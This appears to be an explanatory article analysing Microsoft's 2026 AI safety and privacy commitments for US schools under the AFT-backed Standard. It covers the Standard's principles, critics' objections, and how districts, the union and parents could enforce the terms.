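# Calls for more than Microsoft's 2026 safety and privacy commitments for AI in schools

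## What did Microsoft promise schools, and what was new in December 2026?

In September 2026 Microsoft signed an agreement on the safety and privacy of the artificial intelligence (AI) products it sells to American schools. The terms are in the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a 31-page text of ten principles better known as the National AI Safety and Privacy Standard (the Standard). The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, created it. On 2 December 2026 Microsoft added a guide that explains its school products to families. The same day, Keierleber reported in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*, an article for the education news site EdSurge, that some observers wanted more than the company had promised.

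One of them was Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn mother of three who joined other parents in 2025 to demand a halt to AI in New York City's classrooms. She called the Standard "a giant nothingburger" because she thinks it does not adequately address AI's effects on children's learning and well-being. Justin Spelhaug, president of Microsoft Elevate, the part of Microsoft that oversees its work with schools, told Keierleber that the terms were an opportunity to "raise the bar" and to answer some of the sceptics' concerns. He said about two dozen school districts had expressed interest in adding the terms to their contracts.

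Clancy's complaint is about how the software affects children who use it, however well the company guards the data, but most of the Standard concerns data, security and the terms on which schools buy software.

### The parties

The AFT says it has 1.8 million members, including college faculty, government employees and nurses as well as school staff. Its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), has about 200,000 members. AFT president Randi Weingarten, UFT president Michael Mulgrew, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, announced the agreement together.

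Microsoft's formal counterparty is the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), which the AFT set up to train teachers to use AI, not either union. The Academy dates from July 2025, and Microsoft is one of three AI companies that help fund it, according to Sparks's *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (2026). It aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030, according to K-12 Dive's *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* (2026). Weingarten signed for the Academy, under her title as president of the AFT, and Smith signed for Microsoft.

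No school district signed. A district gets the protections in its own contract with Microsoft only if it asks for them, and one that has asked is called an adopting district. The terms are extra clauses added to the district's existing contract, and Keierleber calls them "riders" in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, a second version of the EdSurge report. The signature pages also have room for other AI companies, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since adopted the Standard too.

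### From signature to guide

The AFT had wanted rules of this kind for some time. In 2024 it published nine principles for the use of advanced technology in schools. In a May 2026 speech, Weingarten called for an enforceable data privacy standard and a ban in elementary schools on AI tools that pupils use directly. The AFT says the talks with Microsoft took months.

Smith and Weingarten signed the commitments on 7 September 2026. They became public on 9 September through a press conference in New York and a joint release that the AFT and Microsoft (2026) each published. New York City and Los Angeles had restricted pupils' use of AI about a week earlier. The commitments run for two years from signature and continue after that only if both sides renew them in writing. They were almost three months old when the family guide brought them back into the news, and nothing in the EdSurge report suggests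 that Microsoft changed them in December.

Accounts differ on what was due to happen on 1 November, the date between those two events. Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reported Smith as saying that the protections would take effect that day for every district Microsoft works with, whether or not the district did anything. Sparks likewise wrote that they would apply to existing contracts from that date. In its fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, Microsoft commits only to making the protections available to every US district from 1 November. Districts can then add them to new or existing agreements without renegotiating or renewing anything. The signed text limits the duties to customers who have "opted in", and it should carry more weight than a remark at a press conference, so 1 November seems to be the day the offer opened. Smith may have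 meant that Microsoft would treat all its school customers alike in practice.

### The ten principles

The Standard applies to generative AI products that a company designs and markets primarily for education. Its main category of protected information is Covered Data: student data, plus the data of educators, administrators and the school itself. De-identified technical and usage data, which the text calls Telemetry Data, fall outside that category. In brief, the ten principles are these:

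1. Training: Microsoft may not train or improve AI models on Covered Data, apart from a narrow exception for safety and security.
2. Data minimisation: Microsoft may collect only what a product strictly needs, and practices such as behavioural tracking and biometrics require the customer's written approval.
3. Ownership: Covered Data belong to the customer and its students, and Microsoft may not sell them or use them for advertising.
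4. Human oversight: AI may not make decisions for educators and students without meaningful human review or prior approval, and Microsoft may not offer companion-style chatbots.
5. Accountability: Microsoft must hold or pursue independent certifications, report data breaches within 72 hours and face contractual remedies if it breaks the terms.
6. Security: Microsoft must protect data with encryption and access controls, and have outside experts test its defences every year.
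7. Families: Microsoft must publish plain-language material about its products, and families must have a way to ask questions.
8. Equity: Microsoft must build in accessibility, test its tools across student groups and fund an independent study of how they perform.
9. New features and exit: customers get notice of significant new features, control over them, and free export of their data.
10. After the contract: the bans on training and on sale are permanent, and duties to delete data and report breaches continue for a time.

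### Federal law, and who answers for what

Two federal privacy laws already applied to schools and their suppliers, and both still do. Where the Standard is stricter, its terms govern as far as the law permits.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which Congress passed in 1974, protects education records at schools that receive federal money. Parents may inspect their child's records and ask for corrections, and a school generally needs a parent's written consent before it discloses identifiable information from those records. One exception that is important for software lets a school share records with a contractor that does a job the school would otherwise do itself, provided the school keeps direct control over how the contractor uses them. A teacher acting alone can easily fall outside this exception. In August 2026, Sparks reports, Anthropic clarified that teachers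 who uploaded pupils' work to Claude for Teachers might breach FERPA unless their district had given additional approval, because the work could identify individual children.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), passed in 1998, requires companies to get verifiable consent from a parent before their online services collect personal information from a child under 13. Gioino points out that COPPA predates generative AI by more than two decades and does not address the training of AI models. Weingarten gave a similar reason for seeking a contract, saying that the people who wrote FERPA had never envisaged AI.

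How these duties apply to Microsoft depends on whether it acts as a data controller or a data processor, a distinction best known from European data protection law. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, while a processor handles the data on someone else's instructions. For example, a firm that runs a district's payroll is a processor because it may use teachers' salary and bank details only to pay them. In an addendum to the Standard, Microsoft describes itself as a processor when it provides online services to customers, in this case the Academy. The customer's "documented instructions" include the contract terms and the way the customer configures and uses the product, so an administrator who changes a setting is, in this legal sense, instructing Microsoft.

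This shifts much of the work to schools. If Microsoft were a controller, it would have to obtain any parental consent that COPPA requires for children under 13. Because it is a processor, the district must either get that consent or choose which products to switch off. Microsoft's role is to provide a way to record which of these children have consent. Unlike a controller, Microsoft also doesn't have to run its own process for families to ask what data it holds about their child. It only has to give the district reasonable help in answering. So a parent who wants to know what a Microsoft product has stored about her daughter should usually expect to deal with the school district.

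### The December guide

The guide of 2 December is meant to make some of this easier to follow. In it, according to Keierleber, Microsoft explains to parents in plain language how schools use its AI tools and which controls let educators make sure the tools are used effectively.

That is close to what Microsoft had already agreed to produce. Under Principle 7 of the Standard, the company has 90 days from the effective date to prepare a plain-language guide to the main features of its educational AI products. The guide must explain what the features do, whether they are on or off by default, and any relevant controls for administrators. Microsoft must also give families and educators answers to common questions about how the products work, privacy, safety, security and responsible use. Before finishing these materials, it must meet with the Academy to review them and consider the Academy's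 comments in good faith. It must then send them to its US education customers, put them on a public website, offer webinars about them and review them with the Academy every year.

The commitments are effective "from the date signed", and both signatures are dated 7 September. If the 90 days run from that date, they end on 6 December 2026, and Microsoft published its guide four days before the deadline. K-12 Dive reported that the agreement would go into effect on 1 November, and counting from then would put the deadline at 30 January 2027. The earlier deadline fits the wording better. It also fits how Microsoft handled a parallel duty. The company had the same 90 days to make the protections available to districts that asked for them, and it opened the offer on the 55th day after signing.

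The guide appears to fulfil an obligation from September and is probably not a new concession to the critics. This is an inference from its timing and subject matter, and the fact sheet supports it. In the fact sheet, Microsoft promised to give education leaders and families clear information about how its AI products work in the classroom, the controls schools have and the safeguards for students.

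Default settings decide whether a district has to act to bring a tool into the classroom or to keep it out. Microsoft has used both approaches. It says millions of educators, staff and students aged 13 and over use Copilot Chat, its general chatbot. When the company opened Copilot Chat to teenagers in the summer of 2025, administrators were to grant students access according to their institution's plans, as THE Journal's *Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot to Become Available for Teen Students* (2025) reported. Learning Zone, by contrast, is an app in which teachers create AI-powered lessons and assign them to pupils. Microsoft (2025) notified administrators that it would enable this app by default for all education customers from 1 January 2026, and that administrators could opt out at any time.

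Even when a tool is off by default, its behaviour depends on what the district has entered. Microsoft advises administrators preparing for Copilot to register their institution as a school or a university, check the age group attached to each account, and set who may create and use agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. Parents can see little of this from home. They can learn from a general guide which controls exist and how Microsoft sets them by default, but they have to ask their district which settings it has chosen.

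A parent also cannot hold Microsoft to what is in the guide. Under Principle 7, the family materials are general information only. They are not product warranties, service commitments or representations to any customer, and no third party may rely on the section or enforce it. If Microsoft failed to produce the materials, only the Academy could object, and its sole remedy would be the notice, discussion and correction procedure in Principle 5. If the guide wrongly listed a feature as off by default, and a parent therefore did not object to the product, Principle 7 would give neither her nor her district a claim against Microsoft. An adopting district would have to show that Microsoft had broken a term of the district's own contract.

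## Who asked for more, and what did they ask for?

Josh Golin wanted a law that, unlike Principle 7, would let individuals sue. He is executive director of Fairplay, a US nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, and responded on 9 September, the day the agreement became public. Elizabeth Laird, a director at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, and Michael Mulgrew, the UFT president who had helped to announce the Standard, also voiced reservations that month. Kelly Clancy and the student privacy lawyer Amelia Vance spoke to Keierleber for the EdSurge report of 2 December.

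Better privacy terms from more companies would meet much of what Laird asked for, but no contract with a software supplier could satisfy Clancy, who wants the software out of classrooms for now.

### September: Golin and Laird

In Fairplay's *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (2026), Golin credited the unions with securing important protections, especially the strong limits on data collection and the bans on using data for training and advertising.

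His main complaint about the contract itself was that schools have to put it in place and enforce it, which he said they "are not in a position to do". He thinks regulators should do that job, and that Congress and the states should already have set standards for the whole industry, "enforceable through attorneys general and a private right of action". A state attorney general can sue a company on the public's behalf, and a private right of action lets individuals, such as parents, sue it themselves. Either way, enforcement would no longer depend on a district's willingness to fight its own software supplier.

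Golin also objected that the agreement covered only Microsoft. A few days later, in Gecker's *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026), an Associated Press report, he said the safety provisions were meaningful but would work only if all AI companies signed, especially the largest. He said it was "a huge question" whether Google would sign.

Google is the dominant education technology supplier to American schools. In August it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many pupils who use Google Classroom, its learning management system, in schools that allow student access to Gemini. Until then it had kept Gemini off for students under 18. Weingarten told Google about the agreement before announcing it, hoping the company would sign. Google did not answer when Gecker asked whether it planned similar protections. Golin added that schools use thousands of AI-driven products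 from smaller companies, so many classroom tools would remain uncovered even if Google signed.

Golin's demand for more signatures is hard to reconcile with another of his worries. He told Gecker that schools might misread a high-profile framework and assume they ought to use a company's product if the company handles privacy and safety well. If he is right, each new signature would improve the coverage but also strengthen the false reassurance. The two worries are compatible only if schools stop using the products in the meantime, and Fairplay is calling for a five-year pause on generative AI in schools.

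Golin said the agreement avoids "the most important question", which is whether pupils should use AI products in school at all. He said there was no evidence that the products are effective teaching tools for children, and growing evidence that they undermine learning. Keierleber reports a weaker claim from parents around the country, who describe the benefits as unclear.

Golin also said that AI companies hope pupils who use their products all day in class will keep using them at night, when there are likely to be no protections. The contract's protections would presumably still apply if a child logged in to a covered school product at home, but they would not apply to a consumer chatbot.

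Laird was more positive, telling Gecker she was hopeful that the Standard would take "some of the pressure off individual school districts to negotiate with large tech companies". Until now, whether a district got good privacy terms has often depended on how much money it had to spend. A small district that could never have bargained with Microsoft alone can now ask for the same clauses as Los Angeles.

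She also said that the terms go "above and beyond" what the law requires of school suppliers. One example in Gecker's report is a commitment not to use details such as gender, race, age and ZIP code, which can identify a person even after a company has removed the name. But she said that until other companies sign, the agreement highlights how hard it is to set standards for AI without legislation.

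Laird thinks the Standard makes it easier for schools to negotiate a contract, while Golin calls the burden of enforcing one unfair. These views are compatible, because the Standard can save a district months of bargaining and still leave it to detect a breach and pursue the remedy by itself.

### Union leaders who backed the Standard and want more

Mulgrew supports both the Standard and New York City's one-year ban on student-facing AI. He told Sparks that student privacy was "a grave concern" that the new terms start to address. He also said the city needs a project in which teachers already trained in AI look through the materials "before we ever think about lifting" the ban.

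Mulgrew wants teachers to judge the materials before pupils use AI tools again, and a privacy contract cannot do that for them. Unlike Golin, he did not ask for stronger remedies or a new law. The union does not present the contract and the ban as alternatives. In a subheading on its press release, the AFT describes the agreement as one that "Builds on NYC Schools' Screen and AI Ban".

Weingarten heads the union behind the Standard, but she has asked for more than it contains. In May she called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, which none of the ten principles includes. Her worries also extend beyond data. In Route Fifty's *Teachers union looks to states and industry for AI regulation* (2025), she listed chatbot security, privacy, deepfakes and the loss of critical thinking among her fears about AI in schools, and said the union was "really concerned about people and kids'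 thinking". She had voiced a version of Clancy's concern a year before she signed the Standard.

At the September press conference, Weingarten said she wanted other companies to sign too, K-12 Dive reported. She told Gioino that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic had "expressed willingness". OpenAI said in a statement that it looked forward to finalising its own agreement with the AFT. Keierleber names only Anthropic as having joined Microsoft since then.

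Outsiders have some reason for caution about the union, because the AFT negotiates privacy terms with companies that also pay for its teacher training. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have backed the Academy with $23 million over five years. In May, Education Week (2026) reported Weingarten as saying that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the training curriculum. She was less pleased with their progress on safety and privacy, saying they had been slower to sign up fully to the Academy's standards because they would have to change their products. Her criticism suggests the funding had not made the union an easy partner, though it doesn't show whether a union without such funding would have demanded more.

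### December: Clancy and Vance

Clancy's campaign for a moratorium began when her son, then in fourth grade, told her several years ago that AI-powered reading assessments were replacing physical books in his classroom. She told Keierleber that without meaningful guardrails, the use of AI in schools feels like "the Wild West".

The Standard is an attempt at guardrails, and Keierleber thinks it appears to address sceptical parents' concerns directly. It does address some of them, because if the district adopts the terms, a parent who fears that her child's essays will train a commercial model, or that a chatbot will pose as her child's friend, gets a specific promise on each point. But a promise about data would not have kept the books in Clancy's son's classroom. Keierleber does not name the company that made the reading assessments, and if it was not Microsoft, the Standard would not have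 applied to them.

Calling the Standard "a giant nothingburger" gives it no credit, which is too harsh for the document as a whole. Golin also wants schools to stop using these products, but still counted the limits on data as important protections. The phrase is a fairer description of how the Standard handles children's learning and well-being, the two subjects Clancy says it fails to address adequately.

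Vance works in privacy law. She founded and leads the Public Interest Privacy Center, a nonprofit that helps educators protect student data. She is also chief counsel for a student privacy centre at AASA, the School Superintendents Association, according to the biography in Vance's *Regulating AI in Education* (2025). Superintendents run the districts that would have to adopt and enforce Microsoft's terms, so she advises the people who Golin says bear the burden. An older profile from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), *Amelia Vance*, says that she was previously vice president for youth and education privacy at the Future of Privacy Forum and that she has testified before Congress and several state legislatures.

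She told Keierleber that Microsoft's standards are far from the first industry-led effort. With that remark, she pointed to technology companies' earlier promises without identifying a fault in Microsoft's terms.

Her earlier comments give a better idea of the tests she might apply. In July 2025 she spoke to Education Week (2025) about a White House pledge that AI companies had signed. She said it was nice to see so many organisations express interest in helping children and educators, but wanted "fewer pledges and more proactive action", with companies saying what they would do. She also wanted the federal government to check that companies were not making false promises about how safe or effective their products were. She thought the companies' funding for the AFT's new teacher-training programme was more meaningful than the pledge because it came with a clear dollar amount.

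The Standard does well on the first request because it commits Microsoft to specific duties that an adopting district can write into its contract. It can't meet the second, because a contract between a company and its customers doesn't require any federal agency to check anything. Vance made these comments 14 months before Microsoft signed, so they don't show her opinion of the Standard.

### How Microsoft and the AFT replied

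Microsoft and the AFT give critics the same general answer, that others must act because lawmakers have not. Spelhaug told Keierleber that "companies have a very special responsibility" until the law catches up with the technology, and that they need to build standards with unions and school systems. Weingarten said more bluntly in Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI* that the unions had made the agreement because "no one else, including the federal government, has stepped up".

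Golin also blames elected leaders, and he said the unions "should never have been in this position in the first place". But he disagrees with the unions about how a stopgap affects the chances of a law. He fears policymakers will decide, because of the agreement, that they no longer need to restrict AI in schools. Weingarten told Sparks that the AFT would "keep fighting" for federal and state rules. That directly answers his concern as far as the union's own lobbying goes, but it doesn't commit Microsoft to anything. It is hard to predict whether legislators will treat the Standard as a model to copy or as an excuse to wait.

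Both signatories called for legal enforcement. Smith told Sparks that the agreement needed to "have teeth", including audits and legal enforcement, and Weingarten said that anything less than legally enforceable terms would be "simply a wish list". Spelhaug added that districts that adopt the terms can legally enforce them. Golin had said that the work of enforcing the terms falls to schools, not that they were unenforceable, and Spelhaug's reply confirms his point.

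Smith treated whether AI belongs in classrooms as a question for others. He acknowledged "important discussions and debates" about when, how and for what purpose schools should use AI. He told Gecker that Microsoft's responsibility is to provide AI in a form that teachers, children and parents can trust. Weingarten likewise said that parents and educators should control children's education, "not ed tech". This division of responsibility is a reasonable one for a supplier to propose, and it leaves districts free to impose a moratorium. But Microsoft has a stake in the debate, because it sells AI to schools and helps to pay for teachers' training in it.

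Spelhaug came closer to Clancy's position. He said that when schools deploy AI "in a casual way", without teacher oversight, it can hinder pupils' academic progress, and that innovation should never come at the expense of learning or a child's well-being. He also said that AI can be "a pretty valuable tool in many scenarios" when it helps pupils to explore what they are studying and put it in context. He and Clancy agree that the software can do harm, but disagree about whether schools should keep using it while they work out how to prevent that harm.

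Microsoft's account of its own record is less consistent. In its fact sheet, the company says the commitments "reflect principles Microsoft has long championed". Yet Smith acknowledged to Gecker that technology companies had been late to accept that they should bear the burden of protecting students' privacy. Four months before Smith signed, Weingarten was complaining that AI companies were slow to commit.

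### Which gaps the critics named

Golin and Laird praised the limits on data use, and Mulgrew said only that the terms start to address privacy. None of the three pointed to a specific loophole. The detailed criticism came from Sparks, a reporter, who pointed out that Microsoft may use de-identified Telemetry Data to "improve products", and that AI models can often identify the people behind supposedly anonymous data by combining background facts and writing style. She added that no research on this has used student data specifically.

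None of the five critics said that the Standard's arrangements for independent audits were too weak. Mulgrew proposed that teachers review what goes into classrooms, not whether Microsoft keeps its commitments, and Vance asked for federal checks on the White House pledge. In the table, a dash means that the person did not mention the gap in their quoted remarks about the Standard.

| Critic | Enforcement | Data use | Independent checks | Other companies | Learning and well-being |
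|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golin, in September, through Fairplay and to Gecker | Schools cannot carry the burden; wants regulators, attorneys general and a private right of action | Praised the limits | – | Covers only Microsoft; wants industry-wide law | Avoids the question of whether pupils should use AI; wants a five-year pause |
| Laird, in September, to Gecker | – | Praised terms that exceed legal requirements | – | Others need to sign; standards are hard to set without legislation | – |
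| Mulgrew, in September, to Sparks | – | Terms start to address privacy | Wants trained teachers to review materials before the ban ends; did not mention audits of Microsoft | – | – |
| Clancy, in December, to Keierleber | – | – | – | – | Not adequately addressed |
| Vance, in December, to Keierleber | – | – | – | – | – |

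## Who can enforce the commitments, and how?

The Academy can enforce the agreement that Weingarten signed. A school district can enforce the protections only once its own contract with Microsoft contains them. Parents and state attorneys general are not parties to either contract, so they would have to rely on other laws.

### How a district opts in

Under the Standard, any US district that licenses Microsoft's educational AI products can ask for the protections at any time. Microsoft must make the process easy to find and use, and must "work diligently" to add the terms once a district asks. The Standard sets no deadline for adding them, and the 90-day limit applies only to opening the offer. Adopting the terms creates no new duties for the district and does not require it to change how it uses the products, so the main burden is likely to be its lawyers' time.

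If a district already has a data privacy agreement with Microsoft, the two sides can add the new protections to it in wording that differs from the Standard's, as long as the result will "meet or exceed" the Standard in substance. The district then doesn't have to replace a contract that follows its own state's rules, but the old and new clauses may conflict.

Northshore School District's *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2024), Microsoft's contract with a Washington State district, could cause such a conflict. It lets Microsoft use de-identified student data to research and develop its educational products, whereas the Standard forbids training AI models on de-identified versions of pupils' work. If Northshore added the ban without deleting the older permission, the two sides could disagree about which clause prevailed, especially as the permission is in an appendix that overrides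 the rest of the agreement. Northshore would have a good argument for the ban, because terms that allowed such training would fall short of the Standard. But it could avoid the dispute by stating which document controls, as the Standard recommends.

The Standard does not appoint anyone to check that a district's version is as strong as the original. A district without a specialist lawyer would probably be safer copying the Standard's wording than negotiating its own.

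Before the AFT became involved, districts could already adopt each other's privacy terms with Microsoft. In the Northshore agreement, Microsoft offers the same terms to any other district that signs a short acceptance form. It may withdraw the offer after three years, or sooner if the relevant laws or products change materially. These older terms have no specific rule on training AI models.

### How many districts have adopted the terms

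The two dozen districts that Spelhaug mentioned on 2 December had expressed interest but had not necessarily signed. Neither Microsoft nor the AFT appears to have published the number of adopting districts or named any. The United States has roughly 13,000 public school districts, so even if all two dozen signed, they would be only about one in 500, though their share of pupils could be much larger if they include big cities. The offer had been open for only a month, so the figure is a poor guide to eventual take-up.

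These numbers would matter less if the Standard applied to all of Microsoft's school customers from 1 November, as Smith had said it would, according to Gecker and Gioino. Microsoft could have done that by changing its general licensing terms. But its *Summary of Changes* (2026), a running log of updates to those terms, does not mention the Standard, although the November entries cover new products and the responsible use of AI. This is only weak evidence that the Standard did not apply to everyone, because the log is a summary and Microsoft could have used another document. Still, a district that wants to rely on the protections should get them in writing.

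Anthropic may have taken a different route by extending its terms to all its school customers at once. Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, reported that the terms would apply to the company's existing agreements with districts, and that they took effect on 10 November. The AFT (2026) announced that the deal made the standards enforceable in "thousands of U.S. K-12 schools". But the text Anthropic signed does not require that extension, because it has the same wording as Microsoft's about making protections available "upon request". The union may instead have been counting schools that could ask for them.

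### What the Academy can do

If the Academy believes that Microsoft has broken the Standard, the two sides must first discuss in good faith how to put things right. Microsoft then has a "reasonable" period to fix any breach that it can fix. The length depends on the problem's complexity and risk, and on how long Microsoft needs to make and test the repair. The Academy and the AFT may not expel Microsoft merely because a repair is unfinished, as long as it is working diligently on it. If the two sides disagree about whether a breach occurred, how long the repair should take or whether it is good enough, their senior representatives must consult before the Academy can revoke Microsoft's participation.

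Revocation is possible only for a material or repeated breach that this process has failed to resolve. Microsoft would then have to stop presenting itself as a participant and record its removal on the public web page that lists its certifications and security incidents. The Academy and the AFT could announce the decision, but they would normally have to give Microsoft five business days to comment on the statement first. They could not present a disputed allegation as settled.

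Losing its place in the Standard would embarrass Microsoft, but it would not remove the company's products from any classroom. Microsoft's fact sheet suggests stronger enforcement, summarising Principle 5 as "fix violations, or AI use is paused or ended". The Academy may pause or refuse deployment if Microsoft fails to supply a required document or evaluation. That power seems to cover only the Academy's own use, since it has no authority over what a district buys.

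When harm is under way, the Academy, the AFT or an adopting district can go to court for an injunction (an order to stop) without waiting for this process. The Standard lists prohibited AI training as one of the grounds for an injunction. This is probably the Academy's strongest power, because Microsoft would have to obey a court order even if it did not mind losing its place in the Standard.

Damages would be less useful to the Academy. The Standard sets no fines or fixed sums, and damages normally compensate a claimant for its own loss. If Microsoft misused the work of a district's pupils, the Academy itself might lose almost nothing.

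### What an adopting district can do

An adopting district can act without the Academy's permission. It may end its contract over a material breach that Microsoft has not fixed, and it may seek damages or any other remedy its agreement or the law allows. In the AFT press release, Mulgrew described this as the power to "end agreements and seek damages from bad actors who break the rules".

Some districts may already have a stronger right to leave. Northshore School District can end its privacy agreement and its service contracts with Microsoft over any breach of the privacy terms, even an immaterial one, without giving the company time to fix it. The Standard preserves any greater protection in a district's existing contract, so a district like Northshore should lose nothing by adopting the terms, provided it does not replace its termination clause with a weaker one.

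A district's damages could also be small. The Standard gives districts the remedies "available under its agreement", so any limit on liability in the district's Microsoft licence would presumably still apply. Business software licences commonly cap what the supplier must pay, often at about a year's fees, and exclude indirect losses. Northshore's privacy agreement has no cap, but it leaves the other terms of the district's licence in force. Under a one-year cap, a district that had paid $30,000 for the product that year could recover no more than $30,000, however many pupils the breach affected. The Standard does not require Microsoft to raise a cap, so a district that wants damages to be a credible threat would have to persuade the company to do so.

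The union negotiated protection for itself that the Standard does not give districts. If a district or a user sues the Academy or the AFT over one of Microsoft's educational AI products, Microsoft must defend the case and pay any final judgment, or any settlement it approves. A district would have to look for similar protection in its own licence, even though a parent seems more likely to sue a school district than a teachers' union.

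### How long the commitments last

The Standard runs for two years, but Microsoft can leave sooner, without giving a reason, on 60 days' written notice. The Academy can remove Microsoft early only for an unresolved breach. A company facing removal could therefore leave first. It might also avoid having to announce its departure on its public web page, because that duty seems to apply only to companies the Academy has removed.

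The document also gives two different durations for the agreement. The introduction to the ten principles sets the two-year limit, but under the general terms at the end, the agreement runs "for the term specified in the applicable service agreement". This most likely means that Microsoft's participation lasts two years, while each customer is protected for as long as its contract lasts.

On that reading, a district that has already opted in is fairly safe if Microsoft leaves. Under the Standard, revocation does not cancel obligations in a district's contract. The same should hold if Microsoft leaves voluntarily, because the district's contract is a separate agreement. At renewal, however, Microsoft could offer the product without the protections. A district that had not yet opted in could no longer require Microsoft to offer them.

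The bans on training and sale have no end date, so even after a contract expires, Microsoft could not train a model on the work it had collected. When the Standard ends for any reason, Microsoft must give customers at least 30 days to export their data free of charge before deleting it.

### If Microsoft trained a model on pupils' essays

Suppose that in 2027 a Microsoft employee reveals that the company trained a general AI model on essays that pupils wrote in one of its educational AI products. The training had no safety purpose, so the Standard's narrow exception does not apply.

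An adopting district would have the clearest claim. It could ask a court to stop the training immediately, demand a repair, and end the contract if Microsoft failed to provide one. If Microsoft relied on the safety exception, it would have to prove that the exception covered what it did. But it isn't obvious what a repair would be. Deleting the essays would not remove what the model had learned from them, and the Standard does not expressly require Microsoft to delete or retrain the model. The district could ask a judge to order either, though the judge might think it out of proportion to one district's loss. The district would also struggle to put a dollar value on the students' essays.

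A district that had not adopted the Standard could not rely on it, but might have a claim under its existing contract. Under terms like Northshore's, it could argue that Microsoft had used student data for something other than the agreed services. It could then end the contract and sue in its home county under its own state's law. Microsoft's best defence might be that it had first removed the students' identities and was using the essays to develop its educational products, which those terms allow. Microsoft could not use that defence against a district that had adopted the Standard.

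The district could still opt in after the news broke. Because the training ban covers data Microsoft collected earlier, opting in late should stop any further use of the old essays. It probably would not give the district a claim over past training.

The Academy's position would depend on whose essays Microsoft had used. If they came from an adopting district, the Academy could seek an injunction, begin the repair process and eventually revoke Microsoft's participation. If they all came from non-adopting districts, Microsoft could argue that it had not broken the Standard, because the ten principles cover products it provides to a customer "who has opted in". The Academy could reply that Principle 1 bans training on "any Covered Data", which is defined to include data from any US school customer. Both readings have support in the text. A court would decide between them under the law of the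 Academy's home state. That appears to be New York, because Gecker places the Academy in the UFT's headquarters.

A parent would have no direct claim under the Standard. Its sections on the family materials and the independent equity study expressly prevent third parties from enforcing them. The training ban has no such clause, so a parent's lawyer could argue that families may enforce an adopting district's contract because it exists for the benefit of the district's pupils. The preamble would support this argument, because it gives putting children first as the agreement's only purpose. But courts are often reluctant to let members of the public enforce a government body's contracts, so the argument would be unlikely to succeed. The drafters could have settled the matter by naming families as beneficiaries with a right to sue, as the audit terms in Northshore's contract do for Microsoft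 Corporation.

Federal privacy law would not give the parent a right to sue either. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue to enforce FERPA. The Department of Education enforces that law, and its main sanction is to withhold federal money from the school, which would do little to punish Microsoft. COPPA leaves enforcement to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. The parent could complain to those agencies, put pressure on her district or look for a claim under state law, though states differ on who may sue.

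A state attorney general could not enforce the contracts but could sue under other laws. If some pupils were under 13, COPPA would allow a suit in federal court on behalf of the state's residents. State consumer protection laws also let attorneys general sue companies over deceptive practices. Microsoft says in its fact sheet that student data "will not be used to train AI models", apart from the safety exception, and Smith told reporters that the protections would cover every school with a Microsoft contract. An attorney general could argue that these statements had misled families, even in districts that never opted in. A successful case could help every affected child in the state, but no parent or district could force the attorney general to bring it.

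### Can schools carry the burden?

Weingarten said in the AFT release that the agreement had "real teeth". It does for an adopting district, in the sense that the district can go to court, obtain an order and leave. Common Dreams also reported Golin's objection that schools are in no position to enforce the agreement. The essay example supports him, partly because it depended on an employee coming forward.

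A district cannot see what data Microsoft uses to train its models. The Academy can ask Microsoft each year for a statement, signed by a senior officer, that the company has done no prohibited training, but the Standard does not give districts the same right. Northshore can ask for its own audit if Microsoft's existing reports do not meet its needs, but it would have to pay for the audit, including Microsoft's time.

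A district that found a breach would have to decide whether to pay lawyers to sue one of the world's largest companies for what might be a small sum. Ending the contract would be cheaper, and Microsoft has more reason to fear losing customers than paying capped damages. But a district that runs its email, documents and classwork on Microsoft software cannot leave quickly. The Standard requires free data export and forbids barriers that make switching materially harder. The district would still have to set up new accounts and retrain its teachers.

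Suppliers know how hard it is for schools to leave them. Keierleber reports that Google said it would withdraw its search engine from districts that turned down its AI features. The dispute shows how much pressure a supplier can put on schools that depend on several of its products, though it does not involve Microsoft. Los Angeles, the country's second-largest district, was among those in conflict with Google, and a small rural district would find it harder to resist.

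Districts could enforce the commitments more easily if many of them adopted identical wording, because they could share legal costs and a judgment for one would help the others. The Academy could also seek an injunction itself. But the Standard does not require it to, and the Academy would be suing a company that helps to fund it.

Weingarten's description fits a large district that has adopted the terms, has evidence of a breach and can afford to leave. Golin's objection is more convincing for an ordinary district, which probably wouldn't discover a secret breach and would have little to gain from suing. Enforcement by attorneys general, which he proposes, would solve much of this problem because they can usually demand a company's documents before suing and don't depend on a district's contract.

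He also wants a private right of action, which would let families sue when officials did not act. Alone, it would not help them much in the essay case, since a parent would find it as hard as a district to discover the training or prove a financial loss. A law could address the problem of proving loss by setting a minimum payment for each violation. Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law does this by letting a person claim at least $1,000 from a company that negligently breaks it. Businesses object that such laws encourage mass lawsuits over technical mistakes that harmed no one. That is a real drawback, but the risk of paying $1,000 for each pupil would give Microsoft a much stronger financial reason to comply than the risk of refunding one district's annual fees.

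## What may Microsoft still do with school data?

A district can hold Microsoft to the Standard only for products that the Standard covers. A covered product must use generative AI, and Microsoft must have designed and marketed it primarily for students, educators and administrators who sign in under their school's agreement. The National Academy for AI Instruction's text excludes general-purpose products for productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud computing, software development and workplace assistance, even when a school licenses them.

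In a covered product, Microsoft may still use pupils' data to provide the service, protect users and improve its safety tools. It may also use de-identified technical data to improve its products. For any other product, the school has to rely on Microsoft's ordinary terms.

### Which products qualify

Neither the Standard nor Microsoft's fact sheet lists the covered products. The 2 December family guide may show how Microsoft interprets the definition, but a district could not rely on the guide if Microsoft later took a narrower view.

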